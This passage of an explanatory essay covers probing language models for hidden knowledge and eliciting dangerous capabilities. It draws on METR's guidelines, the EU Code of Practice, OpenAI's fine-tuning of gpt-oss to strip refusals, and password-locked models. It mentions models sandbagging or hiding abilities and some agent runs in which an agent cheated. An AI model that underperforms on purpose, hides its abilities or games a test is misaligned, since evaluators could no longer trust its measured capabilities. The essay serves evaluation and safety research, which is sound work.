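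### The case for credit

The main argument for crediting the model is that the probe is an unlikely source of the answer. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, so it cannot store a list of who is married to whom. Gekhman and colleagues also removed test questions from the probe's training data. If the probe still picks one person's spouse out of hundreds of names, the information most likely comes from the model's parameters.

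They also say such facts matter for safety, because hidden knowledge might surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. An evaluator who applies the best-case rule to an open model has another reason to accept probes, since anyone who downloads the model can train one.

The probe's information also has some practical use. Models were right on 21.2 per cent of questions on average when they gave their most likely answer, and on 23.7 per cent when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. The second figure would have been 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the samples. The samples contained a right answer for about 44 per cent of the questions, so the probe chose one in little more than half of the cases where it could have. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers it missed were lucky guesses rather than signs of knowledge.

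### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe learns from labelled examples, and it may learn to do the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, worked out a way to check for this. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built control tasks in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The model cannot have learned random labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. Researchers then calculate the probe's selectivity:

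$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that scored 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. They also found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than more complex probes of similar accuracy, which supports the use of a simple probe in *Inside-Out*.

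Random labels are a crude control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which is a poor match for the real task. A control can instead target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly. Early states help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat the controls trained on shuffled labels.

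For factual questions, one likely shortcut is familiarity. If a probe trains on whatever answers a model gives, most of the right ones will come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe could then learn to detect whether the model knows the answer without learning to tell which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training on questions the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question, which they got by sampling more randomly from the model.

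This pairing allows another shortcut. The right answer in each pair was the model's top answer and the wrong one was usually less likely, so a probe could score well by detecting which answers the model gives high probability. That would not explain the result for the answers the model never generated, because the probe ranked them first even though the model gave them extremely low probability. A probe might also learn that some record labels or manufacturers are right more often than others, but that would not help much with spouses, where the gap also appeared.

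Sometimes the text of an answer is enough to tell whether it is correct. In the Volvo example, a rule that preferred answers containing a word from the question would rank all six candidates perfectly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a stronger case when they had small models write out the conclusions of logical arguments. Probes on the activations seemed to predict which conclusions were right. So did a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, and for one model it beat the probes by 12 to 13 points. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names offer fewer such clues than whole sentences, so this is a less serious worry for *Inside-Out*, but the same comparison would take little effort to run there.

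Another test is whether a different model's activations work equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. In factual tasks, probes on another model's activations did about as well for two of the three models. This could mean that the probes only detect how hard a question is, but it could also be because the models tended to get the same questions right, about 80 per cent of the time in these tasks. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent in factual tasks and none in mathematics. A model's activations thus contain a little information about its own recall that other models' activations lack. Because the probes were not given a candidate answer, this result does not show that the right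 answer is stored.

Even a signal that comes from the model itself may not track truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared how models produce right answers with how they produce errors that arise from strong associations. A model would make such an error if it named the Haçienda for Oasis because it associates the club with Manchester bands. The internal computations were nearly identical, and the researchers concluded that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, regardless of whether the result is true. A probe trained on such activations would wrongly approve many confident associations. The probe in the Volvo example did resist the association between "B58" and BMW, but that is only one case.

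### Recognition without recall

Liu and colleagues point out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. For example, a model's activations may encode that two people are married without that information affecting the model's answer. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the answer changes. This matters more to a user who needs correct answers than to an evaluator worried about what outsiders could get from the model.

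The 9 per cent result also depends on the researchers putting the right answer on the list. The probe then picked it out, which is recognition, as in a multiple-choice question with hundreds of options. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as answers that a model knows perfectly but fails to generate, which contrasts recognition inside the model with recall outside it. But models often recognise answers they cannot recall even when all the testing is done in words, and the model might have ranked some of these answers first if it had simply judged them. The 40 per cent gap is better evidence of something hidden because it compares recognition with recognition. In every case, the best output method was the one in which the model judged answers it was shown.

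The need for a list of candidate answers also limits what an outsider could do with a probe. To find out who made a certain bus, the outsider could score every manufacturer in a directory. But a question about someone's spouse has about 8.2 billion candidates, as Gekhman and colleagues note. A name that scores higher than 200 wrong answers might not score higher than all the others, and the outsider would have no way to tell.

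Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state facts that seem accessible only through its internals, given the right prompt or context. Their results make this plausible, since models often completed a source passage correctly but failed on direct questions about the same fact. *Inside-Out* leaves room for this explanation. Its prompts told the models to return just the answer, which excluded reasoning, and it says that the wording was not optimised and that a carefully crafted instruction might do significantly better. It did try several versions, and results varied little once the models reliably gave the right type of answer. But it did not try a passage about the bus that stops just before the maker's name, or a chain of reasoning that first recalls other Volvo vehicles.

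A researcher could test the suggestion by taking the facts that a probe ranks first but the model never generates, and prompting the model for them with source passages and reasoning. If the model then generated most of them, the probe would have detected encoded facts that a prompting evaluator could also have reached. If it did not, the case for treating them as a separate category would be stronger. Some of these facts are probably encoded in the model, but until such a test is run, it is too early to say that only a probe can reach them. The evidence is also limited to models with seven to nine billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding from behaviour partly because outsiders cannot read the activations of leading commercial models.

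### Why probes and outputs disagree

Some early researchers took a probe's success as a sign that models "lie", meaning that they assert statements they internally hold to be false. Liu and colleagues examined this idea in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021, using three sets of questions with two possible answers each. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method answered correctly.

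| Questions | GPT2-XL, output | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, output | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes–no questions) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Except on CREAK, the probe was rarely confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. Averaging their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, which would not happen if the probe captured all the information in the output. Liu and colleagues concluded that probes and outputs mostly reach predictions through different pathways, and that intent to deceive was an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

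The comparison was also uneven, as they acknowledge, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning can teach a model new answers, so this does not prove that the original model knew them, but it shows that part of the probe's lead came from its training.

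Villuri and colleagues found a simpler cause of some disagreements, which is that a model can rank conclusions roughly correctly but put its cut-off between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" to every one. They then scored other methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.964 and the model's own output probabilities reached 0.887, so there was less hidden knowledge than the probe's score alone would suggest. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid.

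Moving that cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without a probe. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped nearly as much, and letting the model reason raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent. In a version with eight billion parameters, the gap between the probe and the output probabilities narrowed, with the probe scoring 0.989 and the output probabilities 0.980. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

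This criticism is too strong when applied to *Inside-Out*. $K$ depends only on the order of the answers to a question, so a misplaced cut-off cannot lower it, and Gekhman and colleagues had already included output probabilities in their comparison. The tasks also differ, because a logic problem contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas the model has to recall the name of someone's spouse. The criticism fits the results on GPT2-XL and GPT-J better. Both scored exactly 61.8 per cent on BoolQ and close to 50 per cent on CREAK, as they might if they gave nearly the same answer every time.

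### Disagreement between detection methods

A probe is one of several tools for deciding, without an answer key, whether a model knows the answer to a question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these tools on models including Mistral-7B and several versions of Llama, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and HellaSwag. One was a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations. The others used the probability of the model's answer, its stated confidence, its judgment of whether that answer was correct, whether it asked for more information, and whether it picked an added "none of the above" option.

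For each pair of methods, Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of questions on which both said that the model knew the answer or both said that it didn't. This share fell as low as 7 per cent, even with the same model, questions and prompt. Two coin flips would agree about half the time. Agreement this low means that one method credited the model with knowing nearly everything and the other with almost nothing, so much of the conflict must come from the methods' different cut-offs for counting an answer as known. The usual procedure for setting cut-offs could produce values as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly every answer, and as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly every one.

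Each method's verdicts also changed when the prompt changed in ways that should not affect what a model knows. When the researchers shuffled the answer options in MMLU, the classifier on activations gave the same verdict for 81 per cent of the questions with Mistral-7B and 61 per cent with OLMo-2-7B. When they added one simple example question to the prompt, the figures were 56 and 63 per cent. Some of this instability comes from the models, which often changed their own answers. But reading activations did not make the measurement independent of the prompt. Using larger models did not reliably improve consistency, and some methods were less consistent on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than on much smaller ones.

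The usual score for these methods can stay the same even when many of their verdicts change. It combines the share of reported gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that the method finds. When Mistral-7B reviewed its own answers on MMLU, the score stayed at 0.50 after the researchers shuffled the options or added typing errors and extra spaces, but shuffling the options changed the verdict on 37 per cent of the questions.

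## Why do dangerous-capability tests credit the best result?

People who test models for dangerous capabilities can leave much of the dispute about knowledge unsettled. They are trying to find out what a person with bad intentions could get from a model, and the danger is much the same whether the information comes from the model's parameters or from a web page it found. These tests therefore often include tools that would be off limits in a knowledge benchmark. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to browse the web before testing it on questions about biological threats.

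The usual argument for crediting the best result has three premises:

- A safety test should set an upper limit on what a misuser could obtain.
- A misuser can try many access routes and keep the one that works.
- Missing a real capability costs more than overestimating one.

If all three hold, a tester should credit the model with a capability as soon as one admissible route elicits it. Developers broadly accept this, at least in their stated policies. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that an assessment needs proper elicitation for its findings to be valid. But the premises support a narrower rule than "one success is enough", and they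 require more evidence than a list of successes.

### Upper limits and best results

In guidelines from 2024, METR explains why testers should actively try to draw out a model's capabilities. Someone might steal or download the model and fine-tune it. Even if nobody can, the users of a popular model will try many different prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what the cleverest users will achieve. Active elicitation also makes deliberate underperformance harder, whether it comes from a developer's adjustments or from the model itself.

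Trying many routes does not by itself produce an upper limit, however. Let $R$ be the routes the tester tried and $R^*$ the routes open to a misuser. If $R^*$ includes everything in $R$, then

$$\max_{r \in R} g(r) \le \max_{r \in R^*} g(r).$$

The tester's best result is therefore a *lower* limit on what the misuser could reach. It comes closer to the true figure than an average or a single format would, but the tester still has to add a safety margin or argue that the untried routes would do little better. In an example protocol that METR published alongside its guidelines, the tester adds a margin to a model's score before comparing it with a danger threshold, to allow for elicitation that others may do later.

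$R$ can also contain routes that no misuser would need. Both imaginary models in the Oasis example did best when completing the source passage, but a person who already has that passage could probably read the venue's name in it. Success on that route is weak evidence that the model gives a misuser anything new.

### Keeping the route that works

Someone misusing a model can keep the method that works only if she can tell which one it is. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack on a computer succeeded, but someone who asks for a laboratory procedure and gets five different answers may have no safe way to find out which is right.

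Two of OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss show why it matters whether success can be checked. One used capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string. Finding the string proves success, so a misuser could keep trying until an attempt worked. OpenAI extrapolated from its results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones at least once. It considered that many attempts feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for weaknesses, but a deterrent for an intruder who must stay unnoticed on a live system. The other experiment used multiple-choice biology questions, and the model could not check its answers. OpenAI had it answer each question several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score.

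The argument also leaves open whether to take the best result once for a whole test or separately for each task. Write $g(a,q)$ for the success rate of agent $a$ on task $q$, and $N$ for the number of tasks. Then

$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_q g(a,q) \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \max_a g(a,q).$$

The left side picks the agent with the best overall score, while the right side picks the best agent for each task after the results are in. The gap between them can be large. In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR gave the model a "time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long. METR also calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best agent on every task, and got about 10 hours. It called this figure "significantly biased upward" because the calculation uses whichever agent was luckiest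 on each task and may include runs in which an agent cheated. METR doubted that anyone could build an agent nearly that good if it had only one attempt per task. Someone trying to misuse the models would get closer to the 10-hour figure if they could afford to run every agent and check every result.

METR's headline figures follow the left side but also require more than one lucky success. The time horizon is set at a 50 per cent success rate (METR, 2026), similar to the threshold of $\tau = 0.5$ that Calderon and colleagues used for facts. It is also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A safety decision based only on the central estimate could miss the true capability by a factor of four, even if the tester had tried every way of eliciting it.

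### The cost of each mistake

How much caution a tester needs depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes this as a ratio,

$$L = \frac{\text{cost of releasing a dangerous model}}{\text{cost of an unnecessary delay}}.$$

A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected loss should release the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is at most $1/(1+L)$, which is the same as odds of $1/L$. If a dangerous release would be 100 times as bad as a delay ($L = 100$), she should accept at most about a 1 per cent chance of danger, so even a doubtful success on one route could be enough to justify holding the model back. If it would be only twice as bad ($L = 2$), she could release the model at any probability up to one third, and the same doubtful success might not change her decision.

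The best-case rule is therefore more persuasive for toxins than for, say, spam. It is also more persuasive when a release is irreversible, such as when a developer publishes a model's parameters and can then do little about misuse. But even then, overestimating a model's abilities can lead a developer to pay for protections against a danger that does not exist or to withhold a model that would have done more good than harm.

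METR's protocol limits the harm from falsely crediting a model with a dangerous capability by treating a worrying result as a reason to investigate. It recommends cautious thresholds for the first round of tests. If a model crosses one, the developer should often pause and build more thorough tests before taking expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. False credit is then easier to accept because it results in a delay. METR also warns that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wants.

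### METR's guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines give a procedure for finding a model's best performance. They are mainly for agents that work on their own, but are meant to apply, in principle, to any capability. The evaluator needs one set of tasks for practice and another for the final test. She starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and then gives it the best scaffold available. A scaffold is the software around a model that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason before it acts, use a command line and manage tasks too long for it to take in at once. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator uses whichever performs best.

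She then looks at why the model still fails, and treats each failure according to how easily someone else could remove the cause.

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | Examples | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Has little to do with underlying ability, and a simple fix works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the model submits its answer without checking it | Fixes it, even in the final test, or counts the run as a success |
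| Real | Has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of earlier information | Tries to remove it during practice, but lets it stand in the final test |
| Trade-off | Is easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause trouble in others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget | Either treats it as spurious, or works on it during practice and then lets it stand |

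Counting a failed run as a success goes further than the best-case rule, because the evaluator credits the model with a success that nobody has seen. She does so because she is confident that a small repair would produce it. This is reasonable for a refusal if the model could do the task once it stopped refusing, since a little fine-tuning usually removes refusals. Without a rerun, the evaluator has to assume that the model could do the task.

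The guidelines divide missing knowledge in the same way. A failure is spurious if the model lacks a few facts that would help with tasks in general, such as today's date or how its tools work. The evaluator can put those facts in every prompt. A failure is real if the model lacks expertise in the subject, or a fact or hint that matters only for a particular task. An outsider can easily supply the date and a description of the tools, but to supply a missing step in a dangerous procedure, she would already need the knowledge she hopes to get from the model.

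METR's division between spurious and real failures differs from the division between encoding and recall, because METR asks whether one fix works across tasks. If an instruction to reason first helps the model recall many facts it had missed, the evaluator can add that instruction to every prompt and treat those failures as spurious. But a failure is real for METR's purposes if the model recalls the fact only after seeing a passage written for that one question, even though Calderon and colleagues would say that the model encodes the fact.

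The guidelines ask evaluators to describe why each unsuccessful run failed, so that an outside reviewer can check the descriptions against the records and evaluators can't excuse failures however they like. They also list warning signs, such as an agent scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on repeated attempts at one task. In that case, the task may be ambiguous, the elicitation may be poor or the high scores may be lucky guesses. A tester who recorded only the 9 would miss the problem.

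METR described these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or run experiments to confirm that the three types of failure are natural groups.

### What METR has learned since

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max estimates the effect of spurious failures. Reviewers read records of many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent did not have. Excluding those tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. But METR called this "a highly biased procedure", because the reviewers had looked only at failures. Faults can also make a task too easy to pass, and nobody had looked for those in the same way.

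The 2024 guidelines have the same bias. Under them, an evaluator must examine every run that falls short of the best possible score, but must collect specific evidence that the model has memorised a solution before discounting a high score. Corrections will therefore tend to raise the score. This suits a test meant to avoid missing dangers, but it makes the score a poor estimate of typical performance. Comparisons between models may be less affected, since leaving out the seven tasks raised the horizon of the earlier GPT-5 by the same proportion, about 28 per cent.

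An outside tester also cannot always tell whether a developer has a better way to use its own model. For this report, METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify the statement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

METR (2026) checked its elicitation by comparing its general-purpose scaffolds with software that developers had optimised for their own models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. If METR's scaffolds had been missing much of the models' capability, the specialised software should have done clearly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the general-purpose scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent.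 Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison is reassuring about these two models, though the test may have put the products at a disadvantage. Developers built them for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. The scoring software had also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found this by reading the records and rescored those runs, as its guidelines recommend for spurious failures.

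### The EU Code of Practice

In 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted as guidance for developers. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model can do, or tends to do, so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range "that can likely be attained".

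Under Appendix 3.2, developers who sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least "state of the art" and minimises the risk of under-elicitation, for example by changing the scaffold, allowing more computation, fine-tuning the model or improving the prompt. They must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to the risk they are studying, and the context in which they expect people to use the model, including the tools and software it will have.

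The best-case rule follows from matching misusers but not from matching the expected context, because ordinary users may never find the method that gets the best result. A pharmacist who asks a hospital's chatbot about a drug, for example, will use her own words and whatever software the hospital has bought. Appendix 3.2 does not require consistency across phrasings, so testers could use a realistic prompt to meet the requirement to match the expected context and still learn little about how the model responds to other phrasings.

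The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a potential source of systemic risk and classes it as a propensity, not a capability. A high best-case score does not measure this propensity, because a model can do reliably well with one elicitation method and poorly with several others. The Code's definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities, so an evaluator could read it as a reason to look for a model's lowest scores too. Appendix 3.2 does not explain how to do that, and most of its examples, such as extra computation and better tools, are ways to raise a score.

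The Code is more specific about resources, saying that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations and that evaluators should have enough computing power and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the results. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These resources make a thorough search possible but don't guarantee that it happens.

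The Code's safety chapter concerns only the providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Providers may comply another way, but the Act's obligations are binding, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

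### OpenAI's simulated attacker

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how a tester can try to match a misuser. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of, for instance, several million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. It then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss further with the methods it uses for its own reasoning models.

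It first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. For biology, it then trained the model to search the web and added specialised data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. Testing only the released model would have missed this capability. But in cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor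 time management. On the hardest exercises, which simulate an attack on a whole network, every version scored zero unless it received hints.

OpenAI compared the results with those of its earlier model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and trailed it on the others. The two models did about equally well on tests by the outside organisation SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

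The study may still not have found the model's maximum capability. OpenAI acknowledged that its training data was limited and its scaffolds were simple. It also suggested that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original data, although that would partly teach the model new facts instead of revealing ones it had already learned.

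OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models in the comparison, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This strengthens OpenAI's claim that the release added little to the risk from models anyone could already download, but it does not help establish how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

### When to stop searching

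Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and calls the right amount of elicitation for a dangerous-capability test an open question. It considers it "likely too conservative" for testers to put in more effort than a misuser probably would, since the extra effort could be better used to improve safety in other ways.

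The Code of Practice may require that extra effort anyway. A developer must match the relevant misusers *and* use state-of-the-art elicitation, so if the misusers are amateurs, the second requirement goes well beyond the first. Which policy is better depends on how well a developer can predict who will misuse its model. Matching only the expected misusers saves effort, but the result is too low if someone more capable turns up or if today's expensive methods become cheap. The risk is greater for open models, because people can download one and try new methods on it years later.

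Developers also need to specify what kind of misuser they are testing against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety policies partly on whether they justify their elicitation as comparable to a misuser's. One policy scored 75 per cent on this criterion. It committed the developer to using fine-tuning, tools and several copies of the model working together, with effort scaled to the resources of the relevant misusers. But it did not specify those resources or how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning. OpenAI stated its assumed attacker's budget and skills, which gives readers more specific assumptions to dispute.

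METR's protocol uses a different standard, which is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Evaluators may stop even if years of work might uncover more, but not while easy gains remain. During practice, evaluators following METR's guidelines continue until they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all other major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and another team can later test that claim by looking for one.

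Many testers also stop when further effort no longer raises the score. METR worried that Claude Opus 4.5 was running out of tokens in Claude Code, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. A plateau like this shows that more of the same will not help, but a different method still might. When OpenAI had gpt-oss answer biology questions repeatedly and took a vote among the answers, the score did not improve, though removing refusals and adding a browser had produced large gains on the same kind of material. A tester who had tried only voting could have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

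Evaluators can run out of sufficiently hard tasks before they run out of ways to elicit better performance. METR (2026) said in its February 2026 progress report that the strongest models were close to completing everything its expanded set of tasks could measure. Once a model passes nearly every task, better elicitation can hardly raise its score, so evaluators can no longer use the score to set an upper limit on what the model can do.

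No stopping rule can rule out the existence of a better elicitation method, so some proposals try to make the decision depend less on having found the best one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document their elicitation and submit it, with records of individual runs, to independent review. It also suggests setting the danger threshold low enough to leave room for error. This works like a safety margin on the score, but it raises the chance of a false alarm.

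### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, but how much weaker depends on the search. Kaur calculates its weight from two probabilities. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial draws out harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable. If $n$ independent trials all fail, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

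$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

A factor of 1 means the search provided no evidence of safety, and a factor near zero means it provided strong evidence. The table uses Kaur's illustrative values, not estimates for any real test, and assumes the tester initially considered danger and safety equally likely. A "campaign" is an attempt by an expert who adapts each prompt to the previous replies.

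| Search that finds nothing | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $\Lambda$ | Remaining probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts, rare harm | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 520 fixed prompts, more common harm | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 7% |
| One campaign that separates dangerous models from safe ones | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Two such campaigns | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| One campaign that usually succeeds on either | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |

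When a harm is rare, a tester learns little from 520 prompts that fail to elicit it. She would need roughly 4,400 to learn as much as she would from one campaign that separates dangerous models from safe ones. If a dangerous release would be 100 times as bad as a delay, she would need 9,204 fixed prompts to lower the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1 per cent, and 92,097 if the harm were ten times rarer. Two good campaigns would lower it almost as much. This favours active elicitation over long lists of standard questions, provided the tester counts an expert's hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, as a single trial.

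The campaign in the last row has a high success rate on dangerous models, but it also succeeds on nearly all the others, so its rare failures are weak evidence about which kind of model the tester has. For factual questions, this could happen if a lenient marker accepted vague answers as correct.

The calculation concerns behaviour that a particular kind of search would reveal. Kaur separately considers whether *any* procedure could draw out a harmful answer, and concludes that for rare behaviour a failed search provides almost no evidence on that question. A single success nearly settles it if testers can reproduce the result and a false positive is unlikely. A developer can therefore report that its tests would probably have found a capability that a certain class of misuser could reach, but not that the capability is absent.

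Even the more modest claim requires an estimate of $q_1$, which means running the same search on a model known to have the capability. Kaur calls this a positive control. In 2024, METR similarly recommended trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on a password-locked one like those Greenblatt and colleagues used to test how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their searches succeed on them. A published rate could still mislead, because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that nobody has thought to ask for.

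## When does elicitation supply the knowledge instead of revealing it?

Any capable language model can name the venue of Oasis's first gig if the prompt contains the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk". If every elicitation method were allowed, the best-case rule would credit every model with every fact. Knowledge is supplied when a correct answer comes from the prompt, the training examples or the probe rather than the model under test. Control tasks help researchers detect supplied knowledge in probes, but prompts and fine-tuning need separate checks.

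### What makes a prompt reasonable

Greenblatt and colleagues count a prompt as "reasonable" only if it does not provide the capability, which rules out a prompt containing a French–English dictionary when the task is to translate single words. Other prompts are harder to judge, as this series for Oasis shows.

| Prompt | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Nothing about the venue |
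| Role instruction | The same question, with an instruction to answer as a historian of British rock | Nothing about the venue |
| Related context | A passage on the band's early days that stops before the venue's name | Other facts, which may narrow the choice |
| Hint | "It shares its name with a wooden path by the sea" | Most of the answer |
| Dictionary | A list of 500 bands and the venues of their first gigs | The answer, among many others |
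| Answer | "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" | The answer |

The first two prompts are clearly admissible, and the last two clearly aren't. A model that finds Oasis in a list of 500 bands has shown only that it can read the list. The related context and the hint are harder to classify because each gives the model part of the answer but still requires it to supply the rest.

In principle, an evaluator can measure how much information a prompt supplies. If 64 venues are equally plausible at the start, identifying one takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. A passage that rules out all but 16 supplies 2 bits, and the model must supply the other 4. A hint that leaves only two venues supplies 5 bits. So a model that succeeds with the passage has shown more knowledge than one that needs the hint.

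In practice nobody can count the plausible venues that precisely, but an evaluator can give the same prompt to a person or another model that doesn't know the fact. If they can name the Boardwalk from the passage, the tested model's success with it is weak evidence that the fact was in its parameters, but the evidence is much stronger if they are still guessing.

Whether a prompt is reasonable also depends on the capability being tested. A dictionary supplies nearly everything needed to translate single words but much less of what translating a poem requires.

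### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

The same problem arises when a tester fine-tunes a model, and here it is harder to see what the training supplied. Researchers can study this by fine-tuning models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues used their password-locked models, which they had trained to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. They could measure what a model can do by giving it the password, while an unsuspecting tester would see only its score without the password.

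They then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers, without the password, and tested them on separate problems. For programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that an MMLU answer carries less information than a whole program or worked solution, and is easier to memorise.

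The fourth task was to explain what was wrong with a faulty program. A few demonstrations raised the score a lot, but however many the researchers added, it never reached the score the model got with the password. The demonstrations themselves seem to have been the problem, because the score came close to that level when the researchers instead used explanations from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate.

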